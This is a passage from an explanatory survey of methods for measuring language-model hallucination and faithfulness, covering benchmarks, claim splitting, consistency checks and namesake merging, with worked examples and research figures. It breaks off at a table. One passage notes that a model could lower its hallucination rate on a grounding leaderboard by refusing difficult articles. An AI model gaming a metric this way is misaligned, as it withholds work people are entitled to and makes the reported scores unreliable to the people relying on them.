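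Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because the older tests had become too easy. On LongFact, the set of long-answer questions that SAFE was designed for, GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1% even without web search. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, and the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

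Except in programming, the judge extracts claims from each reply and searches for the cited sources, opening full web pages and PDFs where necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper to say that its test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In programming, the judge instead flags a whole reply if it uses a package, function or option that doesn't exist.

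The hallucination rates below are percentages. The programming row counts replies, the other three subjects count claims, and the average combines them.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
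| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search eliminated most invented references, but many claims still lacked support from their sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they described papers without having the full text.

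These rates are far above the 1% on LongFact, partly because the questions are harder and partly because HalluHard applies a stricter standard to each claim. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with the consensus of two postgraduate students 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the content. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and SAFE agreed with them 81.8% of the time.

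In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Obscure real titles may appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones don't appear at all. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since a guess about a real item has some chance of earning a point.

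The models in the table date from late 2025. Newer ones probably do better, but their developers' own figures call for caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, an archived copy of its announcement from 2:23 p.m. gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Sol's rate was thus about three times Astra's before the revision and almost five times Astra's after it. OpenAI later changed the figures again. It said its fixes gave the best estimate of the models' performance.

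### From accurate claims to an accurate text

A low error rate per claim can still leave many answers with a mistake in them. If an answer contains 40 claims, each has a 98% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

More than half of such answers contain at least one false claim, although the average claim is very reliable. For a 95% chance that all 40 claims are true, each would need about a 99.87% chance of being true.

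Real errors are seldom independent. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, error rates rose in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply turned up again later. When errors cluster in the same answers, more of the other answers are free of errors. If we know only that each of the 40 claims has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that the whole answer is correct could be anywhere from 20% to 98%. It is 20% if no answer contains more than one error, and 98% if every answer with an error has all 40 claims wrong.

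Even an answer with no false claims can mislead. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) point out that scores like FActScore assume a combination of factual claims is also factual. This assumption fails when a biography combines facts about two people with the same name. Their revised score, D-FActScore, addresses this problem.

The assumption is logically sound whenever the claims together contain everything the text says, but splitting can remove some of the meaning. In the bridge example, a flood killed two quarry workers in 1931 and the engineer resigned in 1933 to teach. A model might write, "A flood killed two workers, so the engineer resigned. He then taught." A crude splitter returns three claims: a flood killed two workers, the engineer resigned, and he taught. The source supports all three, but not the causal link expressed by "so". A better splitter would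 add the claim that the engineer resigned because of the flood, and the checker would reject it.

The other small words matter too. Without "then", a checker can't tell whether the teaching came before or after the resignation. Without the previous sentence, "he" could refer to any man, and a search may find evidence about the wrong one.

Splitters also disagree about how many claims a sentence contains. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) had human annotators and seven language models split German administrative documents, following detailed instructions. Agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. They differed most over conditions, sentences joined by "and", and how much context to repeat. For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one claim or two. If the dog was brown but short, the sentence scores 0% as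 one claim and 50% as two. The study was small, and only three documents were split by two people independently, but it used the same kind of unit that FActScore counts.

### Atomic-SNLI

Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, states the assumption that a source supports a statement if and only if it supports every atomic fact in it. To test this, Huang used SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs labelled according to whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A program split each second sentence into single facts, and four existing models judged them one at a time. Huang then combined the verdicts, counting a sentence as entailed only if all its facts were entailed, and as a contradiction if any fact was contradicted.

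Splitting sentences into facts lowered accuracy slightly for all four models, by 0.61 to 0.79 percentage points. The best model labelled 92.38% of the sentences correctly when given them whole and 91.65% when it judged their facts separately. Huang concludes that the rule fails in practice because models judge single facts poorly. One misjudged fact can change the label of the whole sentence, so mistakes accumulate as the number of facts grows.

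The experiment provides little evidence about lost connections between facts, because 89.2% of the 9,824 test sentences contained only one fact. Only 27 contained four or more. A biography written by a model can contain 40 claims spread over many sentences, and SNLI has no texts like that.

Huang also trained small models on sentences already split into facts. On the 149 test sentences with three facts, one model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.6%. On the 25 sentences with four facts, it fell from 88% to 72%, a difference of four sentences. Huang dropped the strict rule in these tests and instead added up the model's probabilities for each label across all the facts, then chose the label with the highest total. This makes a single wrong prediction less damaging, but it also means two well-supported facts can outweigh a false one, which a factuality checker should not allow.

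### Putting the context back

The main response to these problems is decontextualisation, which means rewriting claims so they stand alone. Methods differ in what context they restore. According to Liu and colleagues, SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the company" with names, while a checker called VeriScore keeps details of time and place. *Molecular Facts* (2024), by Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett, aims for claims with enough detail to identify the right person or thing and as little else as possible.

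A claim should be short but still make sense on its own. "He resigned in 1933" is too vague to check, and "The bridge's engineer resigned in 1933" is probably enough. "The engineer who designed the 1931 bridge after the flood resigned in 1933" identifies the same man, but a checker may reject it over the date of the design even if the resignation is correct. Schmidt and colleagues describe the same conflict, in which claims that stand alone tend to become long and short ones often depend on information they leave out.

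TriQua tries to keep the context without making one long claim. A language model turns each fact into a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches any necessary details as separate qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The search query contains all of these parts. The checker then marks the parts that are wrong, and the score is

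TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units,

where each triple and each qualifier is one unit, and repeated units count once. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score two thirds. VeriScore treats it as one claim and would give it nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written for the FActScore study. With their main checking model, TriQua's scores had a correlation of 0.893 with human annotators' scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and differed from them by 8.2 percentage points on average. VeriScore had a correlation of 0.878 and an average difference of 9.0 points, and RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, had 0.892 and 8.5. TriQua had the smallest average difference with each of the five checking models they tried, but its lead over RefChecker was sometimes very small.

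The human scores in that comparison are shares of supported atomic facts, so a method can match them closely and still miss a false impression that no single fact contains. The biographies are from 2023, when models got plain facts wrong far more often than current models do.

Qualifiers can record causes and sequence, so TriQua could represent "The engineer resigned because of the flood" and mark the cause as wrong. The fact would still get half its points for the resignation, though a reader may care most about the reason. A qualifier can modify only its own triple, not another qualifier, so a chain of causes is hard to represent. DoveScore, a metric for longer accounts, checks both events and their order.

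Implied connections are harder still, because decontextualisation and TriQua both start from what a text states. In the misleading bridge summary, no word links the deaths to the construction or to the resignation, so TriQua would probably extract three triples with no qualifiers and score the summary 100%.

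## Measuring consistency with a source, within an answer and across prompts

Consistency is easier to measure than factuality because it requires only text that the checker already has or can easily generate: the source, the rest of the answer, or more answers from the same model. A perfectly consistent answer can still be false, however, and checking whether it is true requires evidence about the world, which can be slow to find.

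### Agreement with a source

The simplest scorers count the words that two texts share. They rate "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge closed in 1931" as very similar because only one word differs, even though that word changes the meaning. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) report in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that such scores match human judgements of accuracy poorly.

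Entailment-based scorers compare meanings instead. SummaC, from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences. For every pair, a model trained to recognise entailment estimates the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence. The simplest version of SummaC keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = (1/n) × Σₛ maxₐ P(d entails s),

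where s runs over the n summary sentences and d over the source sentences (the maximum is taken over d). The score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two sentences of a summary score 0.98 and a third, which the model made up, scores 0.05. The average is 0.67, so a pass mark of 0.5 would let the summary through.

SummaC can also reject a sentence that the source supports. In the bridge example, "The engineer resigned two years after the bridge opened" follows from two source sentences together but from neither alone. AlignScore, from 2023, reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with longer passages of the source. Its model was trained on several kinds of data, including question answering and fact-checking. AlignScore still scores each summary sentence by its best match in the source and averages the scores.

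Other scorers generate questions and answer each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. A vague question or a wrong answer can lower the score even if the summary is faithful.

Model judges read the source and the summary and return a verdict or a grade, for instance from 1 to 5. According to Malin and colleagues, they often agree with people better than other scorers do, but they can be biased. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a test of answers based on long documents, with model judges from three companies because a judge might favour models from its own family.

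Researchers need human labels to test these scorers. RAGTruth, a widely used collection from 2024, contains responses by six language models asked to summarise texts, answer questions from passages or describe structured data. Annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. A true statement therefore counts as an error if the source does not support it, as in most tests of faithfulness.

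Judges have particular trouble with true additions. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, asked models to judge faithfulness and factuality together. They took accurate summaries of news articles and inserted short descriptions after names. In the summary of an article about a woman in custody at a Belfast hospital, adding "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast" made the summary true but unfaithful, while adding "a city in America" made it both unfaithful and false. The test had 1,336 summaries, about a third with a true addition, a third with a false one and a third unchanged.

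GPT-4o had to place each summary in one of the three groups. Its average F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing, and rose only to 0.50 with the best retrieval method. Qi and colleagues then read 30 of the mistakes it made on summaries with true additions when reasoning step by step. In 19 of them, GPT-4o had found nothing wrong, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the addition came from the article. Retrieval corrected at most 11 of those 19. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the inserted phrases are artificial, so current judges may do better on real summaries. But any well-informed judge could make the same mistake, since knowing that a statement is true makes it easier to overlook that the source doesn't contain it.

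### Grounding leaderboards

Grounding leaderboards rank models by how faithfully they use a supplied text. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, relaunched a well-known one in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Each model receives an article, of up to 32,000 tokens, and an instruction to summarise it without inferring anything or using outside knowledge. Vectara's detector then gives the summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is

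summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles the model summarised.

A model can improve its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model agreed to summarise. The rate counts whole summaries, so a rate of 10% does not directly measure the share of claims that are wrong.

At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher on long and technical articles. Developers have replaced most of these models in the year since, so the figures are a baseline and not a guide to the models in use at the end of 2026.

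The December 2025 results in *The FACTS Leaderboard* also show that a model can know many facts without being especially faithful to a source. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on questions answered from memory and 69.0% on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.7% from memory but 69.9% on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score of the leading models, 74.2%, although its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored much higher on memory and search.

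All these rankings depend on the accuracy of an automatic judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, which is shown examples of errors that people have already marked to try to improve its accuracy. With this judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 6.65% and GPT-4o 15.85%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). These rates come from different tasks and a different judge than Vectara's, so the difference between the two sets of rates doesn't measure progress.

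### Contradictions within one answer

A checker can look for contradictions within an answer without consulting a source. It splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with every other, and uses an entailment model or a model judge to assess whether both can be true. The result is a list of conflicting pairs or, for a set of answers, the share that contain at least one.

An answer with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so checking every pair among 40 claims takes 780 comparisons. Pairwise checks can still miss a contradiction that involves three or more claims. Suppose an answer says that work on a bridge began in January 1928, that the work took exactly two years, and that the bridge opened in May 1931 on the day the work ended. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. A judge that reads the whole answer might detect the contradiction, though this is harder in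 long answers.

False alarms usually come from missing context. "The engineer lived in Leeds" and "The engineer lived in York" conflict only if they refer to the same time, so a splitter that drops the dates can create a contradiction that the answer didn't contain. When the conflict is real, at least one claim must be false, but the test doesn't show which.

### Agreement between repeated answers

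Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. The answers should mostly agree if the fact appeared many times in the training data, and are more likely to differ if the model is guessing.

SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks an answer when there is no source to compare it with. It collects several more answers to the same prompt and tests each sentence of the original answer against each of them. In one version, a model judges whether the new answer supports the sentence, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no. The sentence's final score is the average of these, and a high score suggests that the sentence is made up.

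Suppose a model answers the question "When did the bridge open?" ten times. Six answers give 1931 in various wordings, three give 1932 and one gives 1935. If the original answer was 1931, four of the ten don't support it, so its SelfCheckGPT score is 0.4. If it was 1932, the score is 0.7.

Semantic entropy measures how far the answers are spread over different meanings. It puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" belong together as answers to this question. The entropy is

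H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the probability of cluster C. If the model's token probabilities are available, the method can use them to calculate p(C). Otherwise it uses the share of answers in each cluster. In the bridge case,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. A method that compared only the wording could also give 2.30 here, only because the model had phrased every answer differently.

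The clusters depend on how strictly the checker applies entailment. If two of the six answers said "May 1931", a strict checker would put them in a separate cluster, because "May 1931" entails "1931" but not the reverse. The entropy would then rise to 1.28, even though the model was no less sure of the year.

Measures like these are often used to detect hallucinations, but the evidence that they work well is mixed. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 of them, including semantic entropy, on RAGTruth and three tasks in which models answered from memory. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and a measure that did well on one task or model could do badly on another. They used three small models from 2023, because RAGTruth's annotations apply only to the responses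 it already contains. Results may differ for newer models, but a developer would have to test a detector on the intended model and task to find out.

### Prompt multiplicity

Asking a model the same question in different ways can reveal instability that its overall accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions. They mostly varied the prompts by reordering the answer options or the worked examples, but for one set they paraphrased the text.

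They calculated two numbers. Ambiguity applies to a whole benchmark:

ambiguity = questions whose answer changes between at least two prompts ÷ all questions.

A question's self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer to it. Ganesh and colleagues called a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency was at least 80%, and prompt-sensitive otherwise.

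On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time whatever the order of the options, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Yet its ambiguity was about 60%, so it changed its answer to most of the questions at least once. Its accuracy stayed stable because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Of the six models in the main results, one from each family, five had an ambiguity of 50% or more on Med-HALT. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had almost the same accuracy as Llama 2 but an ambiguity of 31%.

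An ambiguity above 50% may be less serious than it sounds. If nine of ten prompts produce one answer and the tenth produces another, the question counts as fully ambiguous. Yet 36 of the 45 possible pairs of prompts (80%) produce the same answer, so the question also just qualifies as prompt-agnostic. Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it. All the models were also small or old by current standards, and choosing from a list is unlike most real use.

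The distinction between stable and unstable errors is still useful. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the order of the options changed, which might at least alert a doctor who asked twice. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were stable, but unstable errors were far more common on Med-HALT.

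Ganesh and colleagues also treat unstable correct answers as luck. They report that models had an accuracy of 25–30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT but were consistently correct on only 15–20% of the questions.

They then examined four detection methods, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three of the question sets. The average detection score differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the methods detect consistency, not correctness. That is a little too strong, since half of the comparisons did show a difference by correctness, but it exactly fits the results on TruthfulQA, where all four methods separated stable answers from unstable ones and none separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

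Retrieval made more answers consistently correct, but it also made answers vary on some questions the model had consistently gotten wrong. The search program, which matched words, often found different documents when the question was reworded, and the model's answer changed with them.

### Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed attempt to sort errors by how they respond to rephrasing. It defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response doesn't express uncertainty. It argues that a false answer without a warning is more dangerous than one that begins "I'm not sure", because the unqualified answer gives the reader no reason to check it.

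Few researchers make this distinction in practice. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant contradictions within one response. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 of whom said hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty. Only 4 said their own work had separated them.

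The rephrasing test begins with a question that the model has answered incorrectly. The researchers ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, combined with different instructions and different settings for the randomness of token choice. They then assign one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the correct answer, but at least one makes the model admit doubt.
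- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer without any sign of doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues reason that a model with a semantic illusion has the necessary knowledge but fails to use it, while one that confabulates probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it. The labels stabilized with about ten paraphrases.

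"Confabulation" has an almost opposite meaning elsewhere. Ganesh and colleagues note that other researchers, including those who developed semantic entropy, use it for plausible answers that vary at random. Kim and colleagues require a confabulation to be wrong every time, but the wrong answer can change. If a model dates the bridge to 1935, then 1940, then 1928, it is confabulating under Kim and colleagues' definition, but Ganesh and colleagues would class its answers as random.

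Kim and colleagues applied the labels to 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions without search. They did this under two schemes. The first used only instructions to answer, and the second added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The detection methods received only the original question in both cases. The table gives average results for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty. The last column is the share of detected errors that the methods corrected.

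| Label | Scheme | Share of errors | Errors missed | Detected errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Answer only | 62% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| Semantic illusion | "I don't know" invited | 64% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | Answer only | 36% | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| Confabulation | "I don't know" invited | 4% | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Answer only | 2% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
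| Expressed uncertainty | "I don't know" invited | 32% | 30.8% | 0.4% |

As the last column shows, the methods corrected almost a third of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which is still low for methods meant to provide the missing fact.

The detection results are less clear. Across all 14 methods, confabulations were somewhat harder to detect than semantic illusions, but the seven methods in the table missed both types about equally often under the first scheme. The 50.4% under the second scheme is based on a small group of errors, and results varied greatly between methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points). Methods that used the model's internal numbers detected confabulations best. Methods that relied on expressions of doubt in the text did worst, as expected when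 the text contains no such expressions.

Kim and colleagues don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, and they also criticise detectors for giving it their highest scores. This criticism is weaker than it looks. The second scheme relabelled most of the former confabulations as "expressed uncertainty" because the model admitted doubt when one of the extra prompts invited it to. Its reply to the original question, which the detector had to judge, was still a confident falsehood that a user would want flagged.

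The criterion for a semantic illusion is also loose, since one correct answer is enough. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt will succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts about 79% of the time. Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly in only 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama in 13%. Some of these cases probably reflect lucky guesses rather than knowledge that the models had failed to use. Still, rephrasing a question is easy, and Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend trying it before adding a search system. Of the 91 papers they audited, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether rewording the question would fix the error.

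### Consistent answers that are false or misleading

Suppose a model has learned from an unreliable website that the bridge opened in 1935. Ten answers all give 1935, so the semantic entropy is 0 and SelfCheckGPT finds full support. Changing the prompt makes no difference, and the answer doesn't contradict itself. Any test that compares the model only with itself will miss this error, however many times it runs. The checker needs evidence from outside the model, which a source can provide, but a faithful summary repeats any errors in its source.

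Source checks can also pass the misleading bridge summary: "The bridge opened in 1931. Two workers were killed. Its engineer resigned." SummaC finds the best match in the source for each summary sentence separately, and all three have strong matches. It discards the other source sentences, including those about the flood and the teaching job. The final score is an average, so reordering the summary's sentences would not change it. MontageLie, a benchmark that arranges true statements into deceptive accounts, exploits this kind of weakness.

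Repeating the request doesn't help much either. Another version of the summary might say that a flood killed two quarry workers. SelfCheckGPT would count that version as support for "Two workers were killed", although the detail it adds would have corrected the reader's mistake.

A model judge that reads both texts in full has a better chance of catching these errors, but only if its instructions ask what a reader would conclude. Most instructions ask instead whether the source supports what the summary states. The usual test collections don't reveal the difference because they contain few such errors. Qi and colleagues inserted false or unsupported phrases but left out errors that depend on how sentences fit together, and RAGTruth's annotators marked only errors in the wording itself.

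## Facts about different people or things merged into one account

When Chiang and Lee asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach with the same name. Wikipedia has a page on each man, and together the pages support every claim in the biography, so its FActScore (the share of claims that the source supports) is 100%. A reader who has heard of neither man will think Dick Hanley was a swimmer who died in his thirties, but no such person existed.

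Two men are named Dick Hanley, and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of only one of them. Decontextualisation normally makes a claim checkable by replacing "he" with a name, but it doesn't help when two people share that name.

Such mergers can harm people. In 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a false claim online that he had convictions for internet luring and sexual assault. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) traces the error to Google's AI-generated search summary, which had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname. The First Nation apologised, and MacIsaac later sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). A checker should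 reject the claim "Ashley MacIsaac has convictions", but it might accept "MacIsaac has convictions" if it finds a report about the other man.

### Search results about namesakes

The most direct cause is a search that returns pages about several people, because the model must then work out which pages describe the same person. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested this with questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people and things that share a name, to find documents about different Michael Jordans, then gave models these documents with the question. A good answer would say which Michael Jordan studied where, but the leading models of the time often left this unclear or merged facts about different Michael Jordans.

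The experiment shows that models could merge namesakes even when the prompt contained separate documents about each one. It doesn't show that such documents are enough to make a model merge them. In Chiang and Lee's own tests, ChatGPT wrote from the same kind of material and kept the facts about most people separate.

### Frequent associations that displace rarer ones

Models also mix up different people when no search is involved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that when a request contains several conditions, a common one can override a rarer one, an effect they named knowledge overshadowing. In a later example, a Qwen model asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning gave Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. The association between Bengio and machine learning had apparently outweighed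 the word "African".

To test the idea under controlled conditions, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements built from randomly chosen tokens. The statements came in two groups that shared part of their wording. A short distinguishing part determined the correct ending, and one group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers then measured

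R = p(common ending | rare prompt) ÷ p(common ending | common prompt).

Suppose a model gives the common ending to 90% of the common prompts, where that ending is right, and to 45% of the rare prompts, where it is wrong. R is then 0.5. R would be 0 if the model never made this mistake, and 1 if the distinguishing words made no difference to how often it gave the common ending.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P, the ratio between the sizes of the two groups:

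R = α log(P/P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The line has to flatten somewhere, because a model can't give the wrong ending more than 100% of the time. R also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and it was higher in larger models. The fitted lines predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

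Zhang and colleagues controlled the training text, and every statement in it was correct, so this is good evidence that imbalance alone can make a model merge facts. There is much less evidence for large commercial models, only a few examples like the one about Bengio, because outsiders can't count how often each fact occurs in those models' training text.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, traced errors of this kind to particular combinations of words. In their main example, a text describes a successful singer born in New York and breaks off after "He is El". The right continuation is "vis Crespo", but the model wrote "ton John", who is English. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely, presumably because he wrote songs for the film. The strength of an association is

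Ψ = log [P(answer contains o | prompt contains s) ÷ P(answer contains o)],

where s is a set of words in the prompt, not necessarily next to one another, and o is the mistaken part of the answer. If s makes no difference, Ψ is 0.

Sun and colleagues randomly replaced parts of prompts to find the trigger words, those most strongly tied to an error. When they kept only the half of each prompt that their method picked and filled the rest with other text, Llama-70B repeated its error 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the best older method. On biographies the rate was only 29%. For Olmo, a small model whose training text is public, the repeat rates correlated at 0.72 with how often training documents containing the trigger words also contained the mistaken answer.

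Sun and colleagues changed the prompts and observed how the answers changed, so the link between certain words and certain errors is well supported. The link to the training text is only a correlation. They also didn't study people who share a name, so their work explains how a model turns "El" into Elton John better than it explains how a model merges two people named Dick Hanley.

### Binding an attribute to the right person

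A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to connect pie with Ann and not with Pete. Researchers call this binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied it in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They ran a model on two versions of a list, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and recorded how the answer changed. The model would answer from the second pair of the new list if the copied state represented "the second pair", or from wherever Ann now appeared if it represented the name "Ann".

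Earlier work on short lists found that models rely on position. In lists of 20 groups, position still controlled the answers at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. The models partly made up for this by using the words themselves. Many of the other answers came from places near the one the copied state indicated, which suggests how an attribute could end up attached to a neighbouring entry. But these answers followed deliberate interference with the model, so they don't show how often it makes this mistake on its own.

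In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied ordinary mistakes in sixteen open models, most of them small. They gave each model eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to identify the right action word. When a model answered wrongly, the probe was right about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight. So in some of these cases, the correct pairing was still present in the model but had not determined its answer.

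They also tried to repair the errors by shifting the model's internal state towards the probe's answer. In a version with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. A random shift of the same size repaired fewer errors. The shift towards the probe's answer also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

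This shows that binding can fail even when the information is present, but not that such failures produce merged biographies, which are much longer than these simple lists and contain many clues about who is who. Stronger models may rarely fail on such lists, since Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models tested, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly.

### AmbigBio and D-FActScore

Chiang and Lee measured how often language models merge people who share a name when writing biographies. They took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia (the AmbigBio dataset), with an average of 4.6 entries per name. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages, which described an average of about 2.2 people. Five models then wrote a biography from the passages: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Tulu, Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which distinguish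 people with the same name. The models also had to cite the passages, but correct citations don't reveal a merger, because each claim comes from the passage it cites.

Their revised score, D-FActScore, takes four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one person.
3. Link each group to the person in the source who matches it best.
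4. Check the claims in each group against that person's page only.

The score is

D-FActScore = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ,

where n is the number of claims in the whole text and sᵢ is the number of claims in group i that the linked page supports.

Suppose the engineer from the bridge example was called Martin Hale, and a racing cyclist had the same name. A model writes, "Martin Hale was an engineer. He was born in 1889. He designed a bridge. He resigned in 1933. He became a teacher. He won a national cycling title. He died in 1952." The engineer's page supports the first five claims and the cyclist's page supports the last two, so the FActScore is 7/7, or 100%. A reader would take all seven to be about one man, so they form a single group. The engineer is the best match for that group, so the D-FActScore is 5/7, or 71%.

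A few words would fix this biography. If the last two sentences began "Another Martin Hale, a cyclist", they would form their own group, the checker would link them to the cyclist's page, and the score would return to 100%. A real example, a biography of John Hemming, had the same two scores, 100% and 71%. It combined a historian of the Incas with two other John Hemmings, one of whom had studied physics at Oxford.

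Three human annotators applied both scores to 300 paragraphs, 100 from each of three models. The scores below are percentages, and the last two columns are averages per paragraph.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader can tell apart | People actually described |
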